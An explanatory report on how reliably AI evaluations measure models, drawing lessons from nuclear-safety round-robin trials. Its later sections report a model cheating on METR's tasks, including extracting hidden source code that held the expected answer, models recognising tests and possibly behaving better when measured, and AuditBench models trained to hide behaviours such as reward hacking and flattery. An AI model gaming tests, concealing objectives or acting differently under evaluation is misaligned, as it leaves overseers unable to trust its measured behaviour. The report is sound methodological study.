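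Testing on withheld data guards against a model that has memorised its training set, but how much more the test shows depends on which data the organisers withhold. If they withhold random points from the same experiments, the model only has to fill small gaps between its training points. It has to extrapolate if they withhold a whole rig or a range of pressures, which is closer to what a safety analysis requires. The formulas that failed on the Grenoble tube in ISP-7 had also fitted their own data well.

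## 2024–2026: joint tests of AI models by national institutes

An AI safety evaluation measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves under specified conditions. Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and others check whether the model refuses harmful requests. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, often a published set called a benchmark. The prompt is the text the model receives, including the instructions and sometimes worked examples. The harness is the software, prompts and tools through which the evaluator runs the model. It can run the model's commands, control how much earlier text stays available to the model, and stop the run at a limit. The grader is what the evaluator uses to determine whether each answer counts as a success. It may be an answer key, a person or a second AI model, known as a judge.

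Since 2024, government institutes have evaluated AI models together. As in an ISP, several teams work on the same specified problem and compare results. Unlike in an ISP, no separate experiment shows how far off they are, because each team's score is itself the measurement. An answer key shows whether the model got a particular question right, but not what share of such questions it would get right if a team ran it well.

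### The network and its exercises

The institutes work through a network set up in 2024. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego, its name changed from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain now coordinates the network.

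| Exercise | First results | Models | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Nov 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore |
| Languages | Feb 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Singapore; Japan and Australia reran one language each |
| Agents: leaks and fraud | July 2025 | Two, unnamed | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
| Agents: cybersecurity | July 2025 | Two, unnamed, open | UK, EU, Australia |

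The network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise by October 2026, although it has issued a document on best practice. The table leaves out the tests that the American and British institutes ran on OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, before its release. NIST, the American standards agency, describes these tests as "separate but complementary". The two teams measured different things, so their results cannot show how much two teams would disagree when measuring the same thing.

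### The pilot: three teams and one model

The pilot is the closest of these exercises to an early international standard problem. In October and November 2024 the three institutes tested the same open model on public benchmarks and met weekly to discuss their work. They documented choices such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. The main source is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

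One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. After the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain.

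The organisers traced the gap to output parsing and to limits on tokens, the words or parts of words in which models read and write text. A model that reasons step by step may write several paragraphs before its final number, which a program then has to find. If the limit cuts the text off before that number, or the program picks out the wrong figure, a correct solution counts as a mistake.

Britain and the United States reported margins of error of 0.6 and 0.5 points. These match the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage:

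s = √(p · (1 − p) / N)

where p is the score and N the number of questions, 1,319 for GSM8K's test set. With p at 0.948, s is 0.6 points. This margin allows for luck in which questions the benchmark contains, but the teams used the same benchmark, so that luck can't explain why they disagreed. The original gap of 6.5 points between Singapore and the United States corresponds to about 86 questions. A reader who relied on the stated margins would have thought such a gap almost impossible. Like the uncertainty bands in BEMUSE, the margins left out the effect of the team's own choices.

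The correction was sound, because a reader of the transcripts doesn't need to know the correct score to see that an answer was cut off or misread. But the teams looked for the fault because their scores differed. If all three had used the same faulty parser, they would have agreed on a score that was too low and had less reason to check.

On the second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, the teams deliberately chose different prompts. The benchmark gives the model a passage and questions about it, some of which cannot be answered from the passage.

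| Team | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The score is the F1 measure, which combines precision P (the share of the words in the answer that are correct) with recall R (the share of the correct words that appear in the answer):

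F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Danube" and the model writes "it flows into the Danube River", one of the five scored words matches (the benchmark's scoring program ignores "the"). Precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33, although the model understood the passage. Prompting for short answers can therefore raise the score without improving the model's reading, which may account for some of the American lead. The American team also spent extra time optimising its prompt and changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the comparison with Britain cannot show which change helped.

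None of the three scores is the single correct one. The American result shows that the model can do at least that well with a carefully written prompt, which matters when testing for dangerous abilities. The British result is closer to what an ordinary user would get. The organisers recommended reporting results across a range of prompting strategies. They also discussed pre-registration, which means agreeing on methods and publishing the plan before the test.

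Only the American team ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The team gave it worked examples in English whatever the language of the question, so part of the gap may come from how the test was run.

### Ten languages: disagreement among the graders

In the second exercise, the institutes mostly worked from a single set of answers and compared how people and a judge model graded them. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Singapore AISI, 2025) gives a first account, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full one. Singapore fixed the models, their settings and the grading guide, and ran the prompts once in each language. The other institutes translated prompts and graded the answers in languages their staff spoke. The prompts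 covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Non-English answers were usually slightly worse than English ones. The judge model's labels differed from the human labels in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model began with a warning and then gave harmful advice, and the judge model labeled the answer acceptable because of the warning.

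An overall rate of agreement can hide how many harmful answers a judge misses. The Japanese team published a full breakdown for 400 prompts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge only | 0 | 0 |

The judge agreed with the human annotators on whether an answer was acceptable in 90% of cases for Model 1 and 95% for Model 2. But it missed half of Model 1's harmful answers and nearly two thirds of Model 2's. Its agreement rate was higher for Model 2 only because that model gave fewer harmful answers. All its errors were harmful answers that it rated acceptable, so an evaluator who relied on it would have concluded that both models were safer than the annotators thought. The true disagreement may be larger, because the Japanese annotators could see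 the judge's verdicts while they worked.

Human reviewers were inconsistent too. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their own verdicts when they looked again. A French and an English annotator gave opposite labels to answers with similar content. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright has expired in Canada, where the Cantonese annotator worked, so the request was not an attempt at misuse there. Vij and colleagues nevertheless attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

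Japan and Australia also ran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether the computing environment mattered. In Japan's run, attempts to inject hostile instructions succeeded against Model 1 in 63.7% of Japanese prompts, so the model resisted about 36%. In Singapore's run, about 50% of the answers to such prompts were acceptable for the worst-performing model in the worst-performing languages, which included Japanese. The two figures probably concern the same model, but humans graded the answers in Singapore's run, while those in Japan's seem to have been graded automatically. The environment is therefore only one possible reason for the gap.

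### Agents: leaks and fraud

The third exercise tested agents, AI models that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a command line. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the aim was to align the institutes' approaches to such tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in two parts.

In the part on leaked information and fraud, Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, while others were harmless but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hostile instruction. All the tools were simulated, and a few agents' outputs mentioned this. Human graders passed an average of 46% of the first model's attempts and 23% of the second's.

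These pass rates are lower than those in the exercise on languages, and Seah and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that agents may be harder to make safe. The scoring weakens that conclusion, because an agent that failed a harmless task by using a tool wrongly was scored the same as one that sent private data to a stranger. Execution failures were common in the harmless tasks, at about 30% in English, so a low pass rate may partly reflect mistakes in carrying out tasks rather than unsafe behaviour. Seah and colleagues recommend separate rates for each kind of task.

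Two judge models graded the same attempts. One disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders. A judge has more chances to make a mistake when it reads a whole sequence of actions than when it reads a single answer. In one case, a judge wrote that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

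The French team simplified the judge's prompt, which had required the judge to identify the type of task even though the organisers already knew it. The Korean team varied the temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are, in eleven steps and found no significant effect on safety.

### Agents: one change at a time

For the cybersecurity part, the organisers used a design much like the one ISP-3 participants had recommended almost fifty years earlier. Three teams, from Britain, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office, first ran an agreed baseline, then each changed one setting at a time while keeping the rest constant. The Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that its AI Office took part.

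The tasks were puzzles in which the agent had to find a hidden string of text, called a flag. Forty came from a hard benchmark, Cybench, and 79 from an easier one, InterCode. The baseline fixed the temperature at 0.7, the number of attempts at ten per task and the budget at 2.5 million tokens, and gave the agent a command line and Python. A flag gives a clear result for a single attempt, because the agent either submits the right string or does not.

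The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on the success rate. In the teams' overall statistical analysis, neither extra instructions to reason step by step nor the removal of one tool had a significant effect. The agents often found a way round a missing tool, for instance by starting Python from the command line. In a separate analysis of the prompts, the extra instructions did lower scores on InterCode, for one model from 67.5% to about 62%. The analysts' choices may explain the difference, because the first analysis pooled InterCode, the easier benchmark, with the harder one, where scores hardly changed.

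The temperature affected one model and not the other, which shows how little it can mean to hold a setting constant. At each step the model gives every possible next token i a score z_i, and the harness picks one with a probability proportional to:

exp(z_i / T)

where T is the temperature. If one token scores 2 points more than another, the model is 38 times as likely to choose it at T = 0.55, but only about 6 times as likely at T = 1.15. For the model labelled E, raising the temperature over that range cut the average score on InterCode by 39%. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because its settings also excluded unlikely tokens from the draw. Two teams can therefore both report "temperature 0.7" and still run a model in different ways, much as two analysts with the same code can write different input decks.

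Counting attempts is another choice. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts and failed them in others, and Model E did so for 39. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97

An evaluator can report that a model solves this task in 30% of attempts, or that it will almost certainly solve the task given enough attempts. The first figure is more useful to a company that wants a reliable assistant, and the second to a defender, because an attacker can try again.

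The organisers also found faults in the tasks. One InterCode prompt told the agent to use "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required the agent to download a file that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of faults like these in 40% of Model F's failed cases and 13% of Model E's. This resembles ISP-40, where every participant received the same wrong steam flow. If several teams run the same faulty task, their scores can agree and all be too low, and only somebody who reads the transcripts will notice.

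### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

Companies have also tried a joint exercise. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran alignment evaluations on the other's public models, and both published the results in August. These evaluations check for unwanted behavior, such as flattering users or helping with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests could run.

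Each company ran its own tests on both its own models and the other's. Models can therefore be compared within one company's results, but the two sets of results do not show how much the evaluators would disagree about the same model. Each company also knew its own models better, so it was more likely to notice when a prompt or tool did not suit them. Both acknowledged that the comparisons were not exact.

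The results on OpenAI's factual questions depend heavily on the scoring. The Claude models declined to answer up to about 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 3 wrong, and another answers 90 and gets 30 wrong. The first makes a tenth as many errors, but the second gives 60 correct answers against 27. The answer key determines which answers are correct, but the evaluator has to decide how to score refusals.

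### One test, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The estimate changed by a factor of more than twenty depending on how METR counted the model's rule-breaking (METR, 2026). A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people rather than how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. The suite has more than a hundred tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

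The horizon comes from a curve fitted to successes and failures. In simplified form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

When a model completes more than half of the longest tasks in the suite, h is longer than any of them and has to be extrapolated from the curve. If β is 0.6, a model that completes 55% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours. At 80% the horizon is about 81 hours, and at 90% about 310. Whether a model passes or fails a few long tasks can therefore change the estimate greatly.

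GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon | 95% confidence interval |
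|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be untrue. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out left little evidence, because the model had cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR calls none of the three results robust. It adds that the amount of cheating can also depend on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks.

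How cheating is scored also affects the ranking of models. Transformer reports that under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. When cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate was far higher than either of theirs.

METR could check whether the model's work passed a task's tests, and it knew how long people needed, but nobody had used another method to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it could handle. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so they were a weaker check than a test by a second team would have been. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR states that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

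### One model and two harnesses

The second case, which involves no cheating, is a September 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that publishes the games, ran the test on the part of the set that is not fully public. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

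| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores on each harness and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort on both, the gap is 36 points. Effort greatly affected the score on the Standard harness but barely changed it on the Provider Adapter harness. On the Standard harness, the model also did better with no extra reasoning than with a little, so even the ranking of the settings is hard to predict. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

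Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two features, keeping the reasoning and compressing conversations, tripled its earlier model's scores. OpenAI was explaining its own product's poor scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support the point that these features matter.

Press reports then mixed results from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW had also published this comparison. Astra scored about eight times as high as its predecessor on the Standard harness, while the mixed comparison implied thirteen times.

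ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under such minimal conditions. The argument for the Provider Adapter is that people play with their memory intact and customers would use the model with these features switched on. Both arguments are reasonable because the two setups measure different things, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

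Each game has a definite goal, and about 500 members of the public had played the games before the benchmark's launch, which gave ARC Prize an independent human baseline for the number of moves. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels. There was no independent standard for choosing between the harnesses. The human results show that people can solve every game, but not whether 62.7% or 99.9% better describes what the model can do.

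## Which practices carry over to AI evaluation and which do not

AI evaluators could copy six practices from the ISPs: a common specification, sealed results, several teams on one problem, repeats with agreed inputs, stated uncertainty, and publication of every submission. Competent teams also get different results when they evaluate the same AI system. The comparison is an inference from the two fields' separate records, not an experimental result. It is weakest where an ISP relies on measured data, because most AI tests have nothing equivalent.

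### Four institutes and one model

Having several teams test one system is useful even without a measurement, as an invented example shows. Four institutes test the same model on the same 200 tasks, each with its own prompts and harness, and report scores of 40, 47, 52 and 61%. The average is 50%. The usual formula gives the sampling error of one such score:

√(0.5 · 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

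The standard deviation between the institutes is much larger:

√((10² + 3² + 2² + 11²) / 3) = 8.8 points

Variances add, so differences in method contribute about √(8.8² − 3.5²), or 8.1 points. That is 84% of the variance, and probably an underestimate, because chance in the choice of tasks affects all the institutes alike. If only chance separated them, a spread this wide would occur about three times in 10,000. But four teams are too few to measure the spread precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 5 to 33 points.

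An institute working alone would not see this spread between institutes. The second institute, for example, would publish 47%, give or take 7 points. A longer test would hardly help, because with 2,000 tasks the sampling error falls to 1.1 points but the spread between institutes falls only from 8.8 points to about 8.2. Evaluators who can fund either more tasks or a second team should usually choose the second team.

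Now suppose the institutes repeat the test with one agreed harness and prompt:

| | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own methods | 40% | 47% | 52% | 61% | 8.8 points |
| Agreed methods | 49% | 50% | 53% | 56% | 3.2 points |

The remaining spread is about what chance would produce, so differences in harnesses and prompts explain nearly all the disagreement. The repeat doesn't show which methods were right. In ISP-41, using agreed constants brought only one more team within the accuracy criteria.

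AI evaluators have an advantage over reactor analysts because they can copy a harness exactly and run it again. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety validated its setup by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on this set of programming tasks, using the same agent software. The Center also found and fixed faults in the framework that ran the tests, and documented its hardware because hardware can affect the results. The match is good evidence that the setup works, but both sets of scores come from the same tasks, so any fault in the tasks would affect both.

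The practice of stating uncertainty carries over if evaluators include the effects of their own choices. In BEMUSE, each team's uncertainty band covered only the inputs that the team had decided to vary. A single institute can likewise vary its prompts, token limits and number of attempts, and report the range of scores. That range will still miss the effects of choices that its staff never thought of changing, which is another reason to involve a second team.

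### One specification for different models

A common specification for an AI test has to cover the prompt, the harness, the sampling settings, the token limits, the number of attempts, the grader and the treatment of cheating. The network's pilot showed the effects of using different token limits or parsers. But a specification that is fair to the teams may still be unfair to some models, because a prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another.

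*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell a test from real use by showing them a transcript and asking questions about where it came from. An earlier benchmark asked every model the same five questions, which had been chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead chose up to five questions for each model from a list of twenty. They tried all 21,699 possible sets on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best one. The best of so many sets scores well partly by luck, so they checked their selection method on transcripts they had held back. The fixed questions had understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For GPT-5.4, the choice of questions made almost no difference.

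The specification could therefore fix the procedure for tuning prompts instead of their wording. Each team would tune its prompts for each model on tasks reserved for tuning, freeze them, and then score the model on different tasks. ISP-53 followed a similar order, with an open phase on straight fuel rods before the blind phase on swollen ones. Some teams would still tune better than others, so comparing teams also requires a run in which everyone uses the same prompt.

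### What to seal and what to publish

AI evaluators usually have no measurement to withhold, but they can hide their scores from each other until everyone has submitted, which takes almost no extra work. In the pilot, the teams corrected their methods after comparing results, so their later agreement was not independent evidence. If they had submitted their scores before discussing them, the organisers would have known both how much the teams originally disagreed and what the corrected result was.

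Publishing every submission also carries over well. Without this practice, an institute or company that runs a model in several ways can publish only the score it prefers. In the invented example, one selective report could give 40% and another 61%, and both would be true. A full record would include abandoned runs and teams that dropped out, though the committee's own rules do not require this.

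An ISP's data remain good for checking codes after publication, but a published AI task can end up in the next model's training data, and then it may no longer measure what it did before. Evaluators can publish their scores, settings and known faults immediately, and share the tasks privately with other institutes until they retire the set.

### Contaminated and faulty test sets

SWE-bench Verified shows how a test set can become less useful over time. Models have to change the code of real open-source software, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 and recommended against using it eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One reason was contamination, meaning models had learned from the tasks or their solutions during training.

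The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty. The best reported score had reached 80.9%, leaving only 19% of the tasks unsolved, so further gains could easily have come from memorised answers instead of better programming.

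OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew that advice too in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of the 731 to be broken (27.4%). In a separate review, software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The faults included tests that required details missing from the instructions and tests too weak to reject incomplete solutions.

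These faults can raise or lower a score. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Some of those passes may have been genuine, and others may have come from weak tests or from the model having seen the solution.

A faulty steam flow permanently spoiled the first blind phase of ISP-40, but an AI evaluator who keeps the transcripts can remove broken tasks and recalculate the score. OpenAI's filter examined the models' failures, so it was more likely to find tests that wrongly fail a model than tests that wrongly pass one. Removing only the flagged tasks could therefore raise scores unfairly. To guard against this, an auditor could also check a random sample of tasks that the models passed. It would help if the auditor didn't sell models, although OpenAI had little obvious reason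 to invent a fault in a benchmark it had recommended.

### Two-year exercises and models that last months

The committee's rules allow about two years for an ISP, and ISP-50 took more than three. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark about five months after endorsing it. An AI exercise that took as long as an ISP would end with a report on a model that few people still used and a benchmark that its main backers had abandoned.

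The slow timetable suits questions about method better than questions about a particular model. BEMUSE used a reactor test more than twenty years old and still revealed a good deal about analysts. AI institutes could similarly spend a year finding out which choices of prompt, harness and grader alter the score of an open model, whose files they can keep unchanged. They could then apply the findings to each new model within weeks. They would have to repeat the study from time to time because some findings will stop holding. For example, a limit of 2,000 tokens that is harmless for one model may cut off the next model's answers.

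### Models that recognise a test

Unlike water in a test rig, an AI model may behave differently when it is being measured. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

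This is close to an upper bound, because the questions prompted the models to consider whether they were looking at a test. Other evidence comes from models that were not asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a developer's finding of internal signals consistent with recognizing a test in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude models. How often models write that they may be in a test varies widely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few explicit mentions in its own tests, and treats that count as a lower bound. Li and colleagues cite other tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs, and a developer's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

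If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the effect on a result is simple to calculate:

measured rate = true rate · (1 − r)

where r is the share of tests it recognises. A model that misbehaves in 5% of real situations would show 3.7% if it recognised 26% of the tests, which is a tolerable error. At 90% it would show 0.5%, and an evaluator might approve it.

The evidence on how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which artificially changing this awareness altered behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. Both results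 can be true, because a model's statements may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The second paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Nothing in the ISP record directly helps with AI models recognising that they are being tested, because physical systems don't do this. The nearest ISP practice is the requirement to state the instruments' error. Li and colleagues similarly suggest reporting how recognisable each AI test is alongside its results. Test designers can also make tests look more like real use, but the scores would then be hard to compare with those from older versions.

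### When evaluators agree and are wrong

The main objection to relying on agreement between institutes is that they may share a mistake, as most of the codes did in ISP-8. Adding more institutes does not cure this. Suppose each score contains an error that all the teams share, with standard deviation b, and an error of the team's own, with standard deviation s. The error in the average of n teams is:

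√(b² + s²/n)

When s is 8.8 points and b is 6, the average of four teams' scores is uncertain by 7.4 points. Using a hundred teams would reduce this only to 6.1. The teams can estimate s from the spread of their scores, but they cannot estimate b from those scores.

Li and colleagues found a shared error of this kind. Six models each scored how test-like real coding conversations seemed, judging about fifty produced by each of the six. None of the conversations came from a test, so a perfect judge would have scored them all at zero. The average scores were 0.41 for conversations produced by Claude Opus 4.5, 0.53 for the GPT models and 0.60 for the Gemini models. Every judge, whichever company had made it, rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the least test-like, so a panel of these judges would have agreed on a difference that had nothing to do with whether the conversations were tests.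 The model that had produced a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores, enough to change which judges appeared best at spotting tests.

OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro have a milder form of the problem. They found similar numbers of broken tasks, but both examined only the 286 tasks that one filter had flagged, so both would have missed any broken tasks among the other 445.

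One reply is that disagreement is informative even if agreement is not. With scores of 40% and 61%, at least one institute must be wrong by 10.5 points or more, whatever the true figure is. Results from several teams can therefore prove that a method is unreliable, but not that it is reliable. If they disagree widely, a regulator knows not to rely on any one score.

Organisers can also choose teams that are unlikely to make the same mistake. Four institutes that share a harness, a judge model and a benchmark are not much better than one at catching errors. An institute that wrote its own tasks and used human graders would add more than another institute using the standard setup. Choosing varied methods conflicts with the wish for a common specification, so an exercise needs one phase with agreed methods, to find the causes of disagreement, and another with deliberately different methods,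 to expose shared errors.

The strongest reply is to find an independent yardstick, and the inspection of reactor steel offers a way to make one.

### Planted flaws in steel

Inspectors look for cracks in a reactor vessel by sending ultrasound into the steel and recording the echoes. American rules set out the procedure in detail, on the assumption that this would make it reliable. The NRC's *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013) recounts how that assumption failed. Experts had shared too high an opinion of the procedures' reliability, and it took an independent check to reveal the error. Trials between 1971 and 1978 gave the first data showing it, and in the field inspectors also missed large cracks that were already leaking.

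The PISC trials (Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components) provided the check on a large scale. In the first, from 1976 to 1979, teams examined thick welded plates containing deliberate flaws. The standard procedure did rather poorly, but some of the flaws overlapped and the organisers could not separate them. *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* (Crutzen) describes the second, in which fifty teams from fifteen countries inspected four test pieces with 120 flaws over two and a half years. The last pieces came back to Ispra in September 1984, and the organisers then cut them open.

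Detection depended heavily on the threshold for recording an echo, which resembles a grader's threshold. Inspectors record an echo only if it is strong enough compared with a reference echo. Lowering the limit from 50 to 20% of the reference raised both the detection rate and the rate at which teams correctly rejected dangerous flaws. A lower limit also means that inspectors record more echoes from harmless features and spend more time on them. Average detection was lower for flaws less than 10 millimetres high, and smooth cracks with sharp edges were the hardest to find. "Special" procedures, which combined standard and advanced techniques, got nearly perfect results, but most took several weeks to process the data.

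Crutzen also tested the effect of a safety margin. Several teams had stated an uncertainty for the size of each flaw, so the analysts added a tolerance to the reported sizes and recounted the flaws that would be rejected. On one test piece, a tolerance of 3 to 6 millimetres was enough for all the special procedures to reject every flaw that should have been rejected. The standard procedures never reached 100% at any tolerance, because a margin can't be added to a flaw that the inspector didn't find. Similarly, a margin around an AI score doesn't help if the evaluators never thought to test for the dangerous ability.

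The inspectors' own choices also affected the results. *Evaluation of the Sizing Results of 12 Flaws* reports that the PISC referees reviewed the errors with the teams and traced a large part of them to human factors or the limits of the scanners, not to ultrasound itself. In the early 1980s, an American laboratory tried to reduce such errors by training teams in an improved procedure, then tested them blind. According to the NRC, the procedure and training had little effect.

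The American code therefore began to require a demonstration. Under rules first published in 1989, inspectors have to find flaws in test samples, some of which contain none, before they may inspect a reactor. If each of M flawed samples gives an inspector the same chance p of success, the chance of passing with at least C correct is:

P(pass) = Σ (M choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = C to M

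On a test with ten flawed samples and a pass mark of eight, an inspector who finds 80% of flaws passes 68% of the time, and one who finds 50% passes 5% of the time. The test screens out most poor inspectors but also fails many good ones, who may need a second attempt. A limit on false alarms stops inspectors from passing by reporting a flaw in every sample.

Later trials showed mixed progress. According to Nuclear Engineering International, blind inspections in the NESC-1 project generally detected flaws better than those in the comparable PISC II trials a decade earlier. But in a more recent trial on welds between different metals, the NRC found that the teams' performance was "highly variable" even though the conditions were less challenging.

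### Planted flaws in AI models

AI researchers have begun to run similar blind tests on language models. They train a model to have a specific hidden behaviour, then ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 audit in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how the training process scores it (reward hacking). This result is encouraging, but with so few teams the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

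AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent so that the researchers can repeat an audit many times. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3, each to have one of fourteen behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a second AI model decided whether any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

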